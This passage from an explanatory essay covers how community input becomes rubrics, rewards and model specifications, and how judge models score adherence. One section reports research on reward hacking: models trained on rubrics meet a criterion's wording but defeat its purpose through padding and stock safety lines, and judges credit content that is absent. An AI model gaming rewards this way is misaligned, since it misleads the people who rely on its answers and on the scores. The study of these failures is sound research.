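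Hamna and colleagues conclude that model judges can't replace people in this setting. They suggest using models to sort large numbers of answers, and people to check the most important or risky ones. That seems reasonable for comparing chatbots, but if a model judge gives nearly everything full marks, a subtly dangerous answer may never reach a person.

### Tests without participants, and tests that last

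Researchers can also test for community preferences without consulting community members. In Lin and Wei's benchmark, GPT-4o wrote descriptions of Reddit communities from their most popular posts. The researchers had to estimate the numbers of upvotes and downvotes because Reddit publishes only the difference between them. A score of 5 could mean 10 for and 5 against, or 100 for and 95 against. In one task, models wrote comments in a community's style, and three model judges decided by majority vote which comments suited it best. One judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the models being tested. This approach covers thousands of communities, more than any workshop programme could reach. But people on Reddit vote for many reasons, including humour and timing, and they did not cast their votes to define how an AI system should behave.

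Workshop results often end up in a report that developers read once. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes borrowing regression tests from software engineering, where developers repeat a fixed check after each update to make sure an old fault hasn't returned. A community's concern would become a test that anyone could run on later versions of a model.

The invented remark from the domestic-abuse workshop, "Don't just tell me to leave. First ask whether it is safe for me to be reading this," could become a test item of this kind. The prompt describes a controlling partner and asks for help. A model judge then checks whether the response asks if it is safe for the user to be reading before it gives any advice, and whether it avoids offering "leave" as the whole answer. A pass would not show that the chatbot waits for a reply, responds safely if the reply is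 "no", or recognises the danger when a user describes it less openly.

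## From written criteria to rewards in training

When a developer trains a model on a rubric, a judge model scores the responses against the rubric's criteria, and those scores become the reward signal. This approach doesn't need a reward model, because the criteria directly define what earns a high score.

### How marks become a score

In the simplest version, the judge gives each criterion a mark of 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it:

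reward = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where w is a criterion's weight and m is the judge's mark. Suppose tenants want a housing chatbot to name the legal deadline when someone receives an eviction notice. They give that criterion a weight of 3 and two minor criteria a weight of 1 each.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the legal deadline | 3 | 1 | 0 |
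| Uses plain language | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a local advice service | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

Suppose response A gives the deadline as "fourteen days from service" and the judge fails to recognise it. A's reward drops to 0, and B gets the higher reward, 0.4, although it never mentions the deadline.

In training, this mistake changes what the model learns. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the model writes only A and B, correct marking gives an average reward of 0.5, so training favours A. The misreading lowers the average to 0.2, so training favours B instead. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) points out that the opposite error, giving credit for something a response doesn't contain, can also reverse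 the direction of training. A single error matters little among thousands of prompts, but a judge that repeatedly misreads the same criterion will steadily train the model to ignore it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, object to the weighted sum because success on minor criteria can make up for failure on an essential one. In their system, a response that fails an essential criterion gets a reward of 0, though someone must still decide which criteria are essential. If the deadline is essential, B gets 0 instead of 0.4. If the judge then misreads A, both responses get 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair, which is better than learning to omit deadlines.

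### Weights, penalties and duplicates

The choice of weights can change the outcome even when the judge makes no errors. If the tenants' three criteria had equal weights, A would score 1/3 and B would score 2/3. Builders often derive weights from priority levels. Fan and Yoon use four levels, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication". They raise the weights of criteria that the model keeps failing, within limits that preserve the order of priority.

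Rubrics can also contain negative criteria, which describe faults. In the formula used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a response earns a negative criterion's weight by avoiding the fault. Suppose the tenants add "tells the tenant to ignore the notice", with a weight of −2. The possible total is now 7, and response A earns 3 points for the deadline and 2 for avoiding the fault, or 5/7. But a response that meets all three positive criteria and also tells the tenant to ignore the notice scores 5/7 too, because the penalty is too small to stop good features from offsetting dangerous advice.

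Criteria from many people will overlap. If three tenants each write a version of "uses plain language" and nobody merges them, the original rubric's total weight rises from 5 to 7. A then scores 3/7 and B scores 4/7, so the repetition reverses their order. Merging the three versions restores the original order but hides that three people made the request independently. A builder could give the merged criterion extra weight to reflect this, though the formula doesn't determine how much.

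### Rubrics written by the public

OpenAI's 2025 study had participants rank responses and also collected criteria that a builder could score in this way. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria into a dataset that pairs each prompt with its own rubric.

After ranking four responses to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10. A negative rating meant the model should avoid the behaviour, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so each has only its writer's rating. Before they began, participants took a quiz that taught them to prefer objective, prompt-specific criteria and to choose sensible weights. They therefore did part of the work of turning their preferences into weighted criteria, in a form that OpenAI had taught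 them.

The researchers used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1", and contradictions, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". They also removed unclear or irrelevant criteria. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained, and the researchers published them in two versions. CoVal-full keeps them all, about 15 per prompt, including typos and conflicts. CoVal-core keeps at most four per prompt, which the researchers produced in three steps, using language models and human review:

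1. They rewrote every criterion in a form that a good response should satisfy. For example, participants had given a negative rating to a response that hints poorer people are lazy, so this became an instruction not to imply it.
2. They merged criteria that repeated an idea and adjusted the ratings.
3. They selected the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with one another.

This process can resolve a conflict between criteria by dropping both. One prompt came from a manager who considered women too emotional for leadership and asked how to legally avoid hiring them. The full rubric includes a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also a neutral tone that doesn't scold the user. Neither is in the core rubric. Another prompt concerned the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one participant's criterion, the response should include relevant Islamic context,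 while under another criterion it should avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core rubric doesn't mention religion, so a response can do either.

For CoVal-full, each criterion that a response meets contributes

average rating × ⁴√(number of people who rated it),

and the researchers divide the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that only its writer rated, at 10. With equal average ratings, a ready-made criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that a participant wrote. The formula also hides intense disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, the average is 0 and the criterion has no effect on the score. CoVal-core simply uses the share of criteria that a response meets.

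The researchers then tested whether these scores predict people's preferences. They recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 newcomers from 31 countries, and used 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked the response that the original participants had liked best, a version rewritten to meet up to three more criteria, and a version rewritten only for general quality. Participants preferred the response with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, against 50% by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one order per prompt, CoVal-full scores agreed with that order on 75% of pairs and CoVal-core scores on 76%.

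Four criteria therefore predicted the combined order as well as fifteen did. But a combined order mostly reflects the majority, so this doesn't show that the core rubrics preserve minority requests. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of "dominant perspectives" among participants. They also caution that when people disagree, any single score reflects one particular compromise, and a low score may only mean that participants wanted different things. They recommend showing which criteria people dispute and reporting results for different groups or weightings.

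Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare models in the GPT-5 family, not to train one. They warn that training a model to score well could encourage long, checklist-style answers that meet the criteria only superficially.

### Public objectives and expert rules

CoVal's participants had to know both what they wanted and which features of a response would achieve it. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Alignment* that different people should make these two judgments. Someone comparing replies to a user in a health crisis may want the user to survive but be wrong about which reply makes that more likely. The researchers therefore asked the public for objectives and mental-health experts for rules of behaviour.

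The researchers tested this design on three kinds of conversation, from general questions about mental health to emergencies. For each kind, they followed these steps:

1. About 300 Americans discussed examples and submitted statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Around ten people voted on each statement, and an algorithm predicted the missing votes.
2. GPT-4 turned statements with broad support into draft objectives, and seven mental-health experts improved the wording.
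3. Another group of about 300 people voted on the objectives. The researchers kept those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group they examined.
4. Experts, with help from GPT-4, produced between 9 and 27 rules. For each rule, several experts judged whether it would help or hurt each objective.
5. GPT-4o marked how well a response followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The reward is the average of these marks, weighted by how much the experts thought each rule would help.

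Support for the final sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%, and no demographic group's support was below 92%. An earlier project used a similar process to write a policy on how a model should behave, but that policy had only 76% support. Konya and colleagues suggest that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. Some of the objectives, such as that the user "avoids impulsive actions", are also hard to oppose.

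To test the reward, experts rated how well 65 responses served the objectives. The reward's scores had a correlation of 0.841 with their ratings. The AUC was 0.964, meaning that when a response the experts judged positively was paired with one they judged negatively, the reward ranked the positive one higher in about 96% of such pairs. Giving every rule equal weight lowered the correlation only to 0.833, so the experts' weights made little difference here.

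These figures measure agreement with experts. Members of the public didn't rate the 65 responses or vote on the rules, and the researchers didn't train a model on the reward.

The division of labour also assumes that experts know best how to achieve the public's objectives. One rule for emergencies is to avoid unsolicited advice such as "You should just break up with your partner." Another is to make recommendations detailed enough to act on immediately. People who have lived with a violent partner may know when acting immediately is dangerous, but this design lets them vote only on the objectives.

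### Criteria inferred from comments

Some people find it easier to comment on a draft than to write a general rule. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) tried to infer rubrics from reviewers' comments on particular passages. Each criterion includes the conditions under which it applies, the concern to raise, how it differs from similar criteria, and examples. The conditions are especially useful because short rules often omit them.

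A language model drafts a rubric from the comments and uses it to predict what a reviewer would write about each passage. Another model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 by comparing it with the actual comment. The drafting model then revises the criteria that led to poor predictions. The researchers ran this cycle ten times and tested the best rubric on new documents.

Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 with the revised rubric. Most of that improvement came from seven tasks with artificial comments, which the researchers had generated from existing rubrics. The revised rubric raised the average score on those tasks by about 2.4 points. On the two tasks with real comments, the gains were only 0.4 points for research proposals and 0.7 for essays.

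The comments on research proposals all came from one reviewer, so that rubric describes one person's standards. Workshop participants would disagree with one another, so a single rubric might not explain all their comments. Yoshida and colleagues used their rubrics to predict comments and revise documents, but did not use them as rewards.

### Meeting the wording without the purpose

Training favours whatever earns the reward, including responses that meet a criterion's wording but defeat its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues studied it by training a small model on medical and science questions, using rubrics written by language models. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in some runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B did so in others. Three leading models then checked the judge's marks.

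With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the checkers' scores improved much less and levelled off. All three checkers rejected 39% of the newly earned credit early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had more than one requirement and the response met only some of them.

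Better grading couldn't correct for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the checkers preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

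Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the criteria may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer but can't list every way an answer might mislead someone. The researchers didn't test this explanation by training on a better-balanced rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medical consultations, where training raised coverage of the criteria by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28.

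A judge may also give credit for content that a response lacks. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines vary by region, but the judge counted the criterion as met. The researchers then removed the content that each criterion required from 1,000 responses that had earned credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of the cases it had originally credited, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70%.

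One of CoVal's published examples seems to contain the same error. A parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", and one criterion requires the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are equally legitimate. GPT-5's reply leaves a blank for the family's belief and does not include that affirmation, yet it gets credit for meeting the criterion.

The projects that involved the public did not train models on the resulting scores, and the experiments that did train models used rubrics written by physicians or language models.

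| Work | Who wrote the criteria | Did the researchers train a model on the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Hitzig and colleagues | Members of the public, alongside ready-made criteria | No |
| Konya and colleagues | Experts and GPT-4, based on public objectives | No |
| Yoshida and colleagues | A language model, based on real or artificial comments | No |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Language models | Yes |
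| Fan and Yoon | Physicians, with later changes by the training system | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Language models | Yes |

These experiments therefore can't show how much a model would exploit a community's rubric, or whether training on one would produce the behaviour its writers wanted. Community criteria might contain more prohibitions, which could discourage padding. They might also be vaguer, which would make a judge more likely to make mistakes.

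### A safety question in the wrong place

The invented remark from the domestic-abuse workshop was "Don't just tell me to leave. First ask whether it is safe for me to be reading this." It could become the criteria "asks whether it is safe for the user to be reading this before giving any advice" (weight 3) and "offers 'leave' as the whole answer" (weight −2).

Neither criterion specifies when it applies. If the builder attaches both to every prompt about domestic abuse, training will reward the safety question even when it makes no sense. The model might ask it of a law student who wants a summary of a statute, or repeat it to someone who has just said they are alone and safe. Asking takes one sentence and earns three of the five points, and no criterion penalises a needless question. The model might also learn to write "I hope you're safe" and go straight to advice, if the judge accepts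 that as a question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar shortcut, in which a stock line about consulting a healthcare provider satisfies a safety criterion without any real thought about safety.

The builder could limit the criterion to users who may be living with an abuser and haven't yet said whether it is safe to read. Fan and Yoon's training method could help enforce that limit. It pairs each prompt with a copy that changes one relevant fact, and gives each version its own rubric. The user might live with the abuser in one version and have moved out in the other, and asking whether it is safe to read would earn credit only where survivors considered the question necessary.

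More general remedies would help less with this problem. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training so the model can't rely on a fixed template, but the needless question would still earn points whenever its criterion was included. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training. To repair this rubric, the builder would have to ask survivors about cases the original remark didn't cover, such as a user who has moved out but still shares a phone account with the abuser.

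## How to check whether meaning survived

Survivors can say which cases a rubric leaves out only if someone shows them the rubric or the model's answers. A project can check its translation of their input at several points, from the first draft themes to the finished model. Mistakes are easier to fix early, because rewriting a sentence takes less work than retraining a model, but only a check on the trained model can show how it behaves.

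### Asking participants what they meant

Member checking, in which researchers ask participants whether an interpretation is what they meant, can begin as soon as there are draft themes or rules. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), researchers invited everyone they had interviewed to take part, and twelve accepted. Each read a 15-page report and discussed every finding with a researcher, who asked whether it matched their experience, whether it was inaccurate or overstated, and what was missing.

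These questions can catch a plain misreading or a missing topic. They are worse at catching vague wording, because participants remember what they meant and may read it into the rule. A wheelchair user who wants a travel assistant to mention steps might approve "put accessibility first" because they assume it covers steps.

### Translating back

In back-translation, a person who has seen only the artefact says what the community wanted, and someone else compares the answer with the original input. Survey researchers use a similar method to check translated questionnaires. A newcomer who reads "put accessibility first" without having heard the discussion about steps would probably describe a wish for general information about accessibility.

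The invented remark from the domestic-abuse workshop was "Don't just tell me to leave. First ask whether it is safe for me to be reading this." Suppose a newcomer sees only the principle "Choose the response that most checks whether it is safe for the user to be reading, and that least tells the user to leave." Their back-translation might be "They want the chatbot to check that reading is safe, and they don't want it to advise anyone to leave." Comparing this with the remark would show that the principle had lost the word "just" and the request to ask about safety first.

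The outside experts who reviewed Bergman and colleagues' rules also saw the participants' statements. This let them spot contradictions, but they might have used a statement to fill gaps in the rule beside it. *C3AI* used its own researchers to check 185 principles that a language model had reworded for training. They left 88.5% unchanged and corrected the rest, including "Choose the response that seems like a friend", which should have said that the assistant, not the response, seems like a friend.

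Back-translation can fail to show that a rule is missing an exception. A sensible newcomer may guess the exception, but a model that applies the rule literally won't.

### Translating twice

Two teams can translate the same input without seeing each other's work. If one writes "mention any steps before the distance" and the other writes "put accessibility first", the rule depended on who translated it, and the project can ask the wheelchair users which version is right. This takes more work than back-translation, so a project might reserve it for the most important rules.

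Bergman et al. and Huang et al. both included this kind of comparison. Disagreement between teams is more informative than agreement, because people on the same project often share assumptions and two teams may agree only because they made the same mistake.

### Trying new cases and the finished model

Comparing wordings won't reveal every consequence of a rule. The project can also set some cases aside before anyone writes the rule, ask participants to judge them, and compare those judgments with the rule's verdicts. The cases must be new to the rule's writers. In Johnson and colleagues' rubric study, the 85% match was measured on images that the rubric's writers had already seen.

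*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a workshop paper from the company Confidential Core AI, tests each rule with four prompts: a direct request, a scenario that contains the issue, a boundary case and an attempt to pressure the model. A project could choose its held-out cases the same way. Boundary cases are especially useful because they show how far participants wanted the rule to extend.

A small set of cases can miss a rare mistake. A rule that fails one case in ten has only a 4% chance of passing all 30 cases in a random set (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), but a rule that fails one in a hundred has a 74% chance. If the rare case is the dangerous one, the project has to include it in the set deliberately.

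Participants' review of the trained model is the last check and the only one that covers the whole process. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan warns that developers might respond to public input by changing their specifications but not their models' behaviour. Participants who saw only the specification couldn't detect this. Soni and colleagues suggest letting people from the same community compare a model trained on the community's preferences with one trained on conventional data. Such sessions can reveal side effects, like the refusal to write a scary story, but they may miss rare situations, and a bad answer doesn't show which step caused it.

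### Recording what happened to each statement

Traceability requires a record that links each rule, label or criterion to the input it came from. For every input, the record also includes which group it came from, whether the project kept, merged or removed it, and why.

The record also helps people interpret a rule later. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that legislatures leave documents that can help courts interpret an ambiguous law, although lawyers disagree about how to use them. The paper finds no comparable record for the rules in constitutional AI.

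A project can use such a record to calculate how much of each group's input it kept. Suppose participants submit 200 statements, including 40 from one small group, and the project keeps 80 of the 200.

| Source | Submitted | Kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 160 | 76 | 47.5% |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 40% |

The overall rate of 40% hides the small group's losses. The project kept four of the group's statements, but would have kept about 16 if group membership had made no difference. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

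The gap therefore needs an explanation, and the 10% retention rate alone doesn't show whether the group's ideas were lost. The record might show that 30 of the 36 missing statements repeated the four that the project kept, in which case most of the group's ideas are still there. Or it might show that analysts removed those 30 as irrelevant because they described a problem that only this group has.

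A high rate of kept statements can mislead too, since a project could count all 40 as kept after merging them into one vague rule. The reasons for removing statements matter as much as the counts, but Huang and colleagues didn't publish how many they removed for each reason. Detailed records can also put people in small groups at risk, because a statement combined with a group label may identify the speaker.

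### Three failures that look alike

A model trained on community input may give a bad answer because the rule misstates the input, because the rule is ambiguous, or because the model doesn't follow the rule. To find out which, the project can collect several bad answers, mix them with good ones, and ask two sets of people:

1. Readers who know the rule but not the original input judge separately whether each answer obeys it.
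2. Participants who don't see the rule judge whether each answer is what they wanted.

The table shows how to interpret the results, using possible rules for the travel assistant.

| Readers of the rule | Participants | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that the answer obeys it | Reject the answer | The rule misstates the input. | The rule is "put accessibility first", and the assistant gives a general notice that never mentions steps. |
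| Disagree with one another | Accept or reject the answer | The rule is ambiguous. | The rule is "mention obstacles first", and readers can't agree whether a steep ramp is an obstacle. |
| Agree that the answer breaks it | Reject the answer | The model doesn't follow the rule. | The rule is "mention steps before distance", and the assistant gives the distance first. |
| Agree that the answer breaks it | Accept the answer | The rule misstates the input, and the model did better by breaking it. | The rule is "mention steps before distance", but the user has already asked about steps and now wants only the distance. |

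An answer can have more than one cause, so the project should correct the rule and repeat the test before retraining the model. Otherwise, retraining may make the model follow a mistaken rule more closely.

*SpecEval* describes a case like the one in the last row. A rule in OpenAI's Model Spec required the model to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. In one example, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. The rule's wording was at fault, but the scores made it look as if the models ignored danger. The researchers decided what the rule was for, a judgment that participants would make in a community project.

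If a model replaces the human readers, its mistakes become another possible cause of a mismatch. Guo and Wolfe at OpenAI compared their grading model's verdicts with human labels on sample responses. Whenever the two differed, someone checked whether the error lay in the rubric, how the model applied it, or the human label.

### How often judges disagree about a rule

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's Model Spec. The table shows how often a majority of the judges found a response non-compliant or ambiguous, in samples of 1,000 requests.

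| Requests | At least one of the five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which the five models' answers differed sharply | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five very different answers all break a specification, its rules may conflict in a way that no answer can satisfy. The researchers found such conflicts when they read individual cases. For example, under one rule, the model should assume that a user has good intentions, while safety rules may require it to refuse that user's request.

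The judges also disagreed with one another. On 5,000 responses, agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 68% to 77%, with an average of 72%. They flagged about 40% of the responses on average, and judges who flagged that share at random would agree

0.4² + 0.6² = 52%

of the time. Their agreement was therefore (72 − 52) ÷ (100 − 52), or about 0.42, of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This matches the figure that the researchers report as Fleiss' kappa.

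In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. The judge o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories sacrificed accuracy. The researchers think most of the disagreements came from differences in interpretation like this one, rather than from oversights. They designed the requests to be difficult, so judges would probably agree more often on everyday ones.

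Real conversations can expose ambiguity too. He and colleagues asked five open models to apply 56 rules, adapted from an earlier Anthropic constitution, to conversations between people and chatbots. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a strict standard, since one dissenter breaks it. But the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations on a rule that a response must show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and occasional errors are unlikely to explain a rate that high.

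Instructions about how to interpret the text, such as reading it narrowly or according to its purpose, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. But judges who agree can still misread the community, as five judges would if they all read "obstacles" narrowly when the wheelchair users meant it to include steep ramps.

A judge model may also interpret a rule differently when the rule is part of a long document. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

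A judge was inconsistent if its verdict on a whole set of rules differed from the verdict implied by its judgments on each rule separately. Judges were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of conversations when applying two rules and 40–80% when applying all 57. Some increase is expected because false alarms accumulate across separate checks. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of answers under each rule has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm in 57 independent checks (1 − 0.98⁵⁷).

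False alarms of this kind can't account for the whole effect, because Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts on individual rules and found that they changed significantly on 65–79% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency. Nobody had established the correct verdicts, so the lenient ones may sometimes be right. Still, a project that tests a community's rule alone should test it again inside the full specification. Asking judges to go through every rule in turn wasn't a reliable remedy, since it made some more consistent and others less.

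### How well models follow the rules

Scores for adherence, meaning how closely a model follows its specification, vary with the test. *SpecEval*, using each company's own model as the judge, found that adherence to the company's own rules was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Guo and Wolfe reported 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking on 596 prompts, mostly simple and realistic, but GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, including its own.

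Rhodes and Singer found that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that applied to it in the Model Spec. Their prompts included attempts to pressure the model. When they had two other judges score the same responses, one model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' ranking stayed the same, which suggests that comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves.

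A community project can therefore learn more by using the same judge to compare a model before and after training. *C3AI* did this with a small model trained on principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution. An independent judge preferred the trained model's answers 63% of the time on a principle against aggression, but only 23% of the time on one about ethical sensitivity. The average across all 58 principles was 45.5%, so the judge slightly preferred the untrained model overall. Both the model and the judge were small and are now old, but the result shows why a project should test each rule after training.

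### When participants saw the results

Researchers have rarely published what happened when participants reviewed what was made from their input. Three projects come closest: Klingefjord and colleagues let people edit their own values cards, Hitzig and colleagues tested the public's criteria on a group that was about 70% original participants, and Dogan surveyed activist groups as they used the feminicide classifiers.

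None of their results shows how many rules participants accepted, corrected or rejected. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model did what the public asked, and OpenAI didn't ask participants to confirm its changes to the Model Spec.

Evidence about member checking from other fields is thin. In the software engineering study, the twelve reviewers generally recognised their experiences in the findings, and the researchers changed none of their interpretations. *REConnect* (2025), which derived principles for designing software with communities, asked partners from 4 of its 26 projects what was missing, overstated or inconsistent.

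### What participants' approval can show

Participants may approve an interpretation out of politeness, especially when they have to answer the researcher who wrote it. People who liked the project may also be more likely to accept an invitation to review. To test for politeness, a project could have someone else run the review and include a few rules that deliberately misstate the input. If participants approve these as readily as the real rules, their approval is weak evidence that the real rules are accurate. The researchers should tell participants about the false rules afterwards.

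People also change their minds, for example after hearing other views, so someone who rejects a rule months later may have changed position rather than found a mistranslation. To tell which, a project can show people their original remark and ask whether they still agree with it. It can also ask people to judge some held-out cases again. If people agree with their own earlier judgments only 85% of the time, a rule that matches those judgments 85% of the time may be about as good as the evidence can show.

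At two minutes a rule, each round of review would take a participant 76 minutes for all 38 STELA rules, nearly as long as the original 90-minute session. For all 44 participants, that is about 56 hours, or roughly $4,200 at the $75 an hour that Bergman and colleagues paid. Survivors of abuse may also find it painful to return to the subject. Back-translation and double translation can reduce this burden, because they need few participants and show which rules most need participants' attention.

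## Who holds authority over the translation

Participants who review a rule can point out a mistake, but only someone with authority over the rule can correct it. That authority consists of seven decisions, which different people can hold:

1. Setting the question: which system, topics and examples will people discuss?
2. Editing the input: who rewrites, merges or removes what people said?
3. Resolving conflicts: what happens when participants disagree?
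4. Refusing a proposal: who can turn down a request that participants support?
5. Approving the result: who declares the artefact ready for use?
6. Revising it later: who can change or withdraw it?
7. Owning the artefact: who controls what others do with it?

The table shows who held each decision in four projects.

| Decision | Anthropic and CIP's public constitution | OpenAI's 2025 study | Johnson and colleagues' image rubrics | Gao and colleagues' news dataset |
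|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Researchers | OpenAI | Researchers, though participants defined "appropriate" | Researchers, though participants added images to the task |
| Editing the input | Researchers | OpenAI, with a reasoning model | Researchers | Researchers and participants |
| Resolving conflicts | Participants' votes, with a cut-off that researchers chose | OpenAI | Researchers | Participants, in discussion |
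| Refusing a proposal | Researchers and voters | OpenAI | Researchers | Unclear |
| Approving the result | Researchers | OpenAI | Researchers | Participants in the Spanish-speaking workshop agreed on working categories |
| Revising it later | Anthropic | OpenAI | Unclear | Participants could propose changes during the project |
| Owning the artefact | Anthropic controlled the model | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |

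In the two company projects, participants had the most influence in the middle of the process. Their votes largely determined which statements entered the public constitution, and their rankings guided OpenAI's search for amendments. But the companies limited that influence by setting the question beforehand, and could limit it again by deciding what to do with the result. According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its later models. Anthropic rejected slightly less than this suggests, because about half the concepts in the public constitution were already in its own.

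Paid labellers usually hold none of the seven decisions, even when they have wide discretion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates labels that serve as evidence from labels that carry authority. It gives Anthropic's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of the first kind. The researchers chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". But the researchers' stated aim was to evaluate their training techniques, not to have the workers define the two words. Whoever collects evidence can weigh it, correct it or set it aside, but nobody can properly do that with a binding vote.

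### Haraway, Callon and Arnstein

Arguments about authority in AI projects often borrow from older work on knowledge and politics. In her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*, Donna Haraway argued that people always see from a particular body, place and history, and that they become more objective by admitting this and answering for what they claim. She rejected the idea that an objective observer sees everything from nowhere in particular, but she didn't conclude that every view is equally good. She warned that people with little power can be mistaken, so their accounts need critical examination too.

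If Haraway is right, nobody can turn community input into rules from a neutral position. Whoever changed "both sides of the political spectrum" to "all sides of a situation" in the 2023 project had a view about what mattered in that sentence. Her argument gives translators a reason to disclose their own positions. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, the team discloses that most of its members identify as White Europeans and says this shapes how they prioritise values such as reliability, privacy and safety. This helps readers look for bias, but it doesn't transfer any decision to participants. Haraway's essay supports holding translators to account, but it doesn't settle who should have the final say.

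Michel Callon described in 1986 how some people come to speak for others. His case was a group of three marine researchers who wanted to restock the scallops of St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany, with a technique they had seen in Japan. He divided their work into four steps:

1. They defined the problem in a way that made their own research indispensable to everyone else.
2. They used equipment and persuasion to hold the scallops, the fishermen and other scientists in the roles this plan gave them.
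3. They negotiated until each group accepted its role.
4. They let a few stand for many. Some larvae that attached to the researchers' collectors stood for all the scallops, and a few delegates stood for the fishermen.

Callon called this whole process translation, using the word to mean more than the rewriting of input. The process later broke down when new larvae failed to attach and fishermen took the protected scallops despite what their delegates had agreed.

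A company that asks the public how its chatbot should behave takes a similar first step, because it has already assumed that the chatbot will exist and that the company will run it. In a close parallel to the fourth step, 1,002 people stood for the American public in 2023. Callon's account raises the question of whether people who did not take part would recognise what others agreed on their behalf. Johnson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by treating participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who shared their identity. Even so, a rubric based on ten people's remarks can end up being applied to every image of a guide cane.

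Callon's steps describe how someone gains the power to speak for others, whether or not that person deserves it. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder is explicitly about who ought to have power. It ranks participation in American urban planning on eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are forms of tokenism, because officials listen but can ignore what they hear. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

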